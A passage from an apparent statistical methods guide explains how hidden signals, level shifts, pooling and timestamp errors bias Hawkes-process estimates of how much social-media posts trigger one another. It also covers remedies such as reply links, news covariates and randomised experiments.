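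Suppose nobody responds to anyone on a topic that averages 100 posts an hour, and the hourly rate drifts with a standard deviation of 50 and a persistence of six hours. Then the variance-to-mean ratio of post counts over long windows is F = 1 + 2 × 2,500 × 6/100 = 301, and the apparent branching ratio is n = 1 − 1/√301 = 0.94. The analyst would wrongly conclude that 94% of posts are responses to other posts.

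The fitted kernel would look plausible too, because its average delay is the persistence time divided by √F, or about 21 minutes here, a believable time for people to reply to posts. The table shows results for other volumes if the rate still drifts by half its mean over six hours and there is no triggering.

| Mean posts an hour | F | Apparent branching ratio | Apparent average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
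| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 3 hours |
| 10 | 31 | 0.82 | 65 minutes |
| 100 | 301 | 0.94 | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3,001 | 0.98 | 7 minutes |

Busier topics appear more contagious and faster to react, even though people post independently in every row. Ranking topics by n could therefore be little more than ranking them by volume.

The problem is harder to notice when some of the triggering is real, because the estimate is then only partly wrong. In the running example, if the background rate drifts with a standard deviation of 2 posts an hour over six hours, F is 5.8 and the apparent n is 0.83 instead of the true 0.6.

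The formula describes the Hawkes process with the same mean and correlations as the data, and a maximum-likelihood fit may give a different answer. Jung and Lee checked this on simulated events with no triggering, whose rate switched between 50% above and 50% below its mean. The formula predicted 0.80, and eight likelihood fits averaged 0.84. For swings of 25%, the formula predicted 0.63 and the fits averaged 0.64.

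Hidden signals can also make one account appear to influence another. In the same simulations, two streams of events followed one signal, the second with a slight delay. The fit gave a branching ratio of 0.64 from the fast stream to the slow one and 0.09 in the other direction, although both true values were zero. If a news agency and a local newspaper covered the same events and the agency was quicker, their posts would show a similar pattern, and an analyst could easily conclude that the agency sets the newspaper's agenda.

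In *Causal Structure Learning in Hawkes Processes with Complex Latent Confounder Networks*, Jin and Huang (2025) treat the hidden cause as an unrecorded stream of events in the same Hawkes network. They prove that an analyst can detect such a stream from the correlations between the recorded streams, but only if enough of them respond to it. The method therefore cannot be applied to the counts for a single topic.

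### Two mechanisms with the same correlations

Hawkes's 1971 paper gave an example of a randomly varying rate that has the same covariances as a self-exciting process. For the topic with 100 posts an hour, a Hawkes process with a background rate of 5.8 posts an hour, a branching ratio of 0.94 and an average response time of 21 minutes has the same mean as the process with a drifting rate and no triggering. The two also have the same variance of the count in windows of every length and the same correlation between any two hours.

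The index of dispersion, Kirchner's regression and spectral fitting use only means and correlations, so they can't distinguish a Hawkes process from a non-Hawkes process with the same means and correlations, however long the record is. Jung and Lee prove that this ambiguity extends to two streams with different reaction times, where the false Hawkes model is also a valid process, with no negative rates.

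The mechanisms do differ in third-order statistics, which measure how skewed the counts are. If a hidden rate varies symmetrically around its mean, the counts are no more skewed than the randomness of individual posts can explain. Triggering produces large families of posts but no equally large shortages, so the counts have a longer upper tail.

Jung and Lee built a test on this difference and tried it on simulated pairs with identical correlations. The table shows how often the test detected the lopsidedness in records that came from a Hawkes process. The test's false-alarm rate was about 5% or lower.

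| Events in the record, roughly | Stronger signal (apparent n of 0.40) | Weaker signal (apparent n of 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 23% | 6% |
| 16,000 | 69% | 8% |
| 66,000 | 100% | 18% |
| 262,000 | 100% | 46% |

An account with 350 posts a week takes almost a year to produce 16,000 events. The test also works only if the hidden signal is symmetric, and signals driven by news rarely are. A scandal can multiply interest in a topic by ten, but no event can push interest equally far below normal. Such a signal skews the counts even if no post triggers another.

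Third-order statistics from two or three related streams can in theory separate triggering from a common signal, including an asymmetric one, but the estimates were unstable even on a simulated record of 6.8 million events.

### Changes of level and mixed records

A hidden signal that jumps from day to day can also inflate the estimated branching ratio n. Filimonov and Sornette simulated trading days with no triggering, so the true n was 0. Each day was a Poisson process with a constant rate, set to that day's real rate of price changes in a stock-index future. They joined the days into two-month records and fitted a Hawkes model to each. The estimates stayed near 1 for almost the whole period from 1998 to 2012, and were still above 0.8 after they removed the shortened trading days.

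Smaller changes also have large effects. Filimonov and Sornette joined two Hawkes records that both had a branching ratio of 0.5 but whose background rates differed by 40%, and the estimated branching ratio was 0.9. When the background rates were equal but the branching ratios were 0.5 and 0.3, the estimate was 0.8, higher than either true value. The fit wrongly attributes the change of level to clustering, as it does with brief episodes of n above 1.

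These results are part of a dispute with Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, who had estimated that markets have a branching ratio close to 1. Filimonov and Sornette show that the same procedure gives a value near 1 even when there is no triggering, so the estimate is not evidence of triggering, though they don't prove that the true value is lower. Posting volume is at least as exposed to this problem, because interest in a topic can easily change severalfold within two months.

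The usual test on rescaled gaps did not reject the fitted Hawkes model on the simulated Poisson days, even though the model was wrong about every event.

Pooling several accounts into one fit causes a related bias, because some accounts post far more than others. *A Mixed Self-Exciting Process to Model Epileptic Seizures* (2026) reports the equivalent problem with patients. In its simulations, models that ignored differences between patients' background rates overestimated the branching ratio and how long the triggering effect lasts.

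Errors in the recorded times can also produce a false n. Filimonov and Sornette simulated a Poisson process with seven events a second, grouped the events into one-second packets, and then spread each packet over a single millisecond. The estimated branching ratio was 0.86. The same could happen to an analyst whose script downloads posts in batches and records download times instead of posting times.

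### Why such a model still forecasts well

A forecaster can be wrong about all of this and lose very little accuracy. When a hidden signal drives the posting rate, recent posts are the best available evidence of the signal's current level, and the Hawkes kernel estimates that level well by taking a weighted average of them. In the example with 100 posts an hour, the 21-minute average delay is a compromise, because a shorter average would be noisier and a longer one would lag further behind the drift.

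The false model gives the best possible forecast among all those that are weighted sums of past posts. It also forecasts the spread well, because its variance for the count is correct for every window. Someone forecasting tomorrow's volume therefore has little reason to care which mechanism generates the posts.

The difference between self-excitation and a hidden signal matters to someone who wants to change the volume. If posts trigger other posts with a branching ratio of 0.94, each extra post should lead to about 17 posts, counting itself, so a company that paid for 1,000 posts would expect about 17,000 in total. If a hidden signal drives the topic and nobody responds to posts, the total would be only 1,000.

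A model can also fit short-term patterns well and still be wrong about longer ones. Jung and Lee fitted models to 12.8 million trading events in the cryptocurrency Solana from August 2026. Two versions fitted the patterns within each hour almost equally well, but the multi-stream equivalent of n was 0.959 in the first and 0.999 in the second. For hourly totals on one of the two markets, the first implied a variance about 1,600 times the mean, and the second about 346,000 times. The observed variance was about 10,000 times the mean. A model that predicts the next ten minutes well may therefore give a very wrong range for the next week.

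### Parameters that trade off against each other

Even when the model is correct, the data may not determine each parameter separately. With an exponential kernel, the branching ratio n is 0.6 if each post raises the intensity by 1.2 posts an hour with a mean decay time of half an hour, and also if each post raises it by 2.4 posts an hour with a mean decay time of a quarter of an hour.

Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *A new method for augmenting short time series* why we can't use short records to distinguish between pairs of jump size and decay rate that have the same ratio, n. Once most responses have had time to arrive, the integral in the log-likelihood depends only on this ratio. The sum over the posts can separate the two parameters only if the record contains enough gaps of about the right length. In an example with six events, the log-likelihood changed by only about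 0.8 over a wide range of jump sizes with the ratio held at 0.9.

Six events is an extreme case, and a year of posts from a busy account gives much better estimates. But for a quiet topic, a statement such as "each post adds 2.4 posts an hour" is much less reliable than an estimate of n. As the previous section explained, n is also hard to estimate during a burst when it is above 1.

Slow responses cause a different trade-off, between triggering and the background rate, because replies that arrive days later look almost the same as spontaneous posts. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, derives how much this limits any estimate of n. For kernels with a power-law tail of exponent θ, the worst-case error of the best method shrinks in proportion to T^(−θ/(2θ + 1)), where T is the length of the record. Under ordinary conditions it shrinks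 in proportion to T^(−1/2), so a record four times as long halves the error. With the tail exponent of the 2011 retweet kernel, 0.242, halving the error takes a record about 70 times as long.

A more flexible kernel doesn't solve this. Herrera-Marín studied fits that use a sum of exponentials, which many analysts use to approximate a power law. Adding exponentials improves the fit, but the model can then attribute some posts to either the background rate or the slowest components with almost no effect on the likelihood. A model that fits better may therefore give a less reliable estimate of n.

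### Covariate weights are associations

Like regression coefficients from non-randomised data, the covariate weights don't by themselves show causation. A protest weight of 0.69 doubles the background rate in the model, but that doesn't mean protests caused the increase.

Protests often happen for reasons that would have raised posting volume anyway. If residents march after a police shooting, some of the posts that day are about the shooting, and people would have written them without the march. A model with a covariate for marches but none for shootings attributes those posts to the march too. Causation can also run the other way, since angry posts on Monday may draw people to a march on Thursday.

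An error in n also affects the interpretation of the weights. Suppose a protest raises volume from 10 to 20 posts an hour for a whole day, adding about 240 posts.

| | Estimated n of 0.6 | Estimated n of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background rate without the protest | 4 an hour | 8 an hour |
| Background rate with the protest | 8 an hour | 16 an hour |
| Protest weight | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Extra posts that the protest prompted directly | 96 | 192 |
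| Extra posts in response to other posts | 144 | 48 |

The weight and the total are the same in both columns, so the explanation changes but the forecast for the next all-day protest hardly does. The effect on total volume is therefore the safer figure to report. For events that last only an hour or two, the weight may depend on n, because responses are still building up when the event ends.

Covariates can still improve a forecast. A march that accompanies a surge in posts helps predict it, whatever the cause, as long as the two keep occurring together. The forecast fails when they stop doing so, for example when a march marks an uncontroversial anniversary.

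### What makes the interpretation safer

Recorded reply and repost links help the most, because the analyst no longer has to guess which post triggered which. On r/ireland, counting links gives a branching ratio of 0.67 without any assumption about the background rate. An analyst who has links can also fit a model to the post times alone and compare the two estimates. If that model gave 0.9 on r/ireland, the excess would suggest that the model omits a signal, or that some new posts respond to earlier ones without linking to them.

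Links still overstate influence in one respect. If a popular post had never appeared, some people who commented on it would have commented on something else. Without a post that drew 50 replies, the board's total would therefore be lower by fewer than 50 comments.

A model can use measured news in place of the hidden signal if the news is a good measure of that signal. Jung and Lee calculated how much false triggering remains between two streams when the model also includes a third stream that follows the same signal almost instantly. Here, a stream's strength is its F − 1, which grows with its event rate if the swings stay in proportion to that rate.

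| Strength of the news stream, relative to each posting stream | False branching ratio from the fast stream to the slow one |
|---|---|
| No news stream | 0.59 |
| Half as strong | 0.45 |
| 5 times as strong | 0.15 |
| 50 times as strong | 0.02 |

If news coverage rises and falls in the same proportion as the posts, a news stream five times as strong as the post stream needs five articles for every post. Few topics have that many, so article counts will usually remove only part of the bias. Scheduled events, such as the kick-off of a match, work better because their times contain no counting noise. The news stream must also be independent of the posts. If journalists write about viral posts, the news covariate will absorb some of the real triggering.

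Any fit has to limit how fast the background rate can change, and those limits partly determine the estimates. *A Semiparametric Discrete Hawkes Model with a Collapsed Gaussian-Process Prior* acknowledges that the background and the triggering are not uniquely identifiable without such added structure. Its model restricts the kernel at long lags so that the kernel doesn't absorb slow trends, and it includes a weekly cycle in the background rate. Without that cycle, the fitted kernel would make people appear to respond to events exactly seven days old.

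The fitted branching ratio n can be too high or too low. Filimonov and Sornette found that a background rate that is too rigid pushes n up, because the model treats every unexplained rise as triggering. For example, trading jumped on 18 September 2007 after a surprise interest-rate decision by the US central bank. A model with the same average daily profile for every day would have attributed much of that jump to trades causing other trades. A background rate that follows total activity too closely pushes n towards 0.

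Some outside changes are also too small to detect. Koyama and Shinomoto show that their method estimates a constant background rate if F would be below 2 without triggering. A rate of 100 posts an hour that drifts with a standard deviation of 2.8 over six hours falls below that limit, but it could still give a Hawkes model with a freely fitted kernel an apparent n of 0.28. Conversely, when they fitted a model with a varying rate and no triggering to a pure Hawkes process, the fit showed nonexistent outside changes if n was above 0.29, which is also where F exceeds 2.

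It therefore makes sense to fit the model with background rates that can change weekly, daily and every few hours, and to report the range of n. If the range is 0.55 to 0.65, the estimate is reasonably robust. If it is 0.2 to 0.9, the data don't determine how much people respond to each other. For busy topics, another check is to estimate n in many short windows, in which the background rate has little time to change. Filimonov and Sornette used windows of tens of minutes in their market studies. But short windows miss slow responses, so these estimates will tend to be too low.

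Only an experiment can measure what an extra post causes. An account's owner can choose at random whether to publish in each period, then compare the topic's volume in periods with and without a post. The effect is hard to detect because it is small relative to the normal variation in volume. In the running example, an extra post leads to about 1.5 further posts, while the count over six hours has a standard deviation of about 17.6. To make the effect three times its standard error, the owner would need about 2,500 six-hour periods with a post and 2,500 without, which would take more than three years.

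The experiment is practical when the expected effect is large. If a post from a prominent account typically leads to 150 further posts, a few dozen randomised periods should show it clearly. The same is true of a paid campaign that starts on randomly chosen days. The result applies only to that account or campaign, so the topic's average n remains uncertain.
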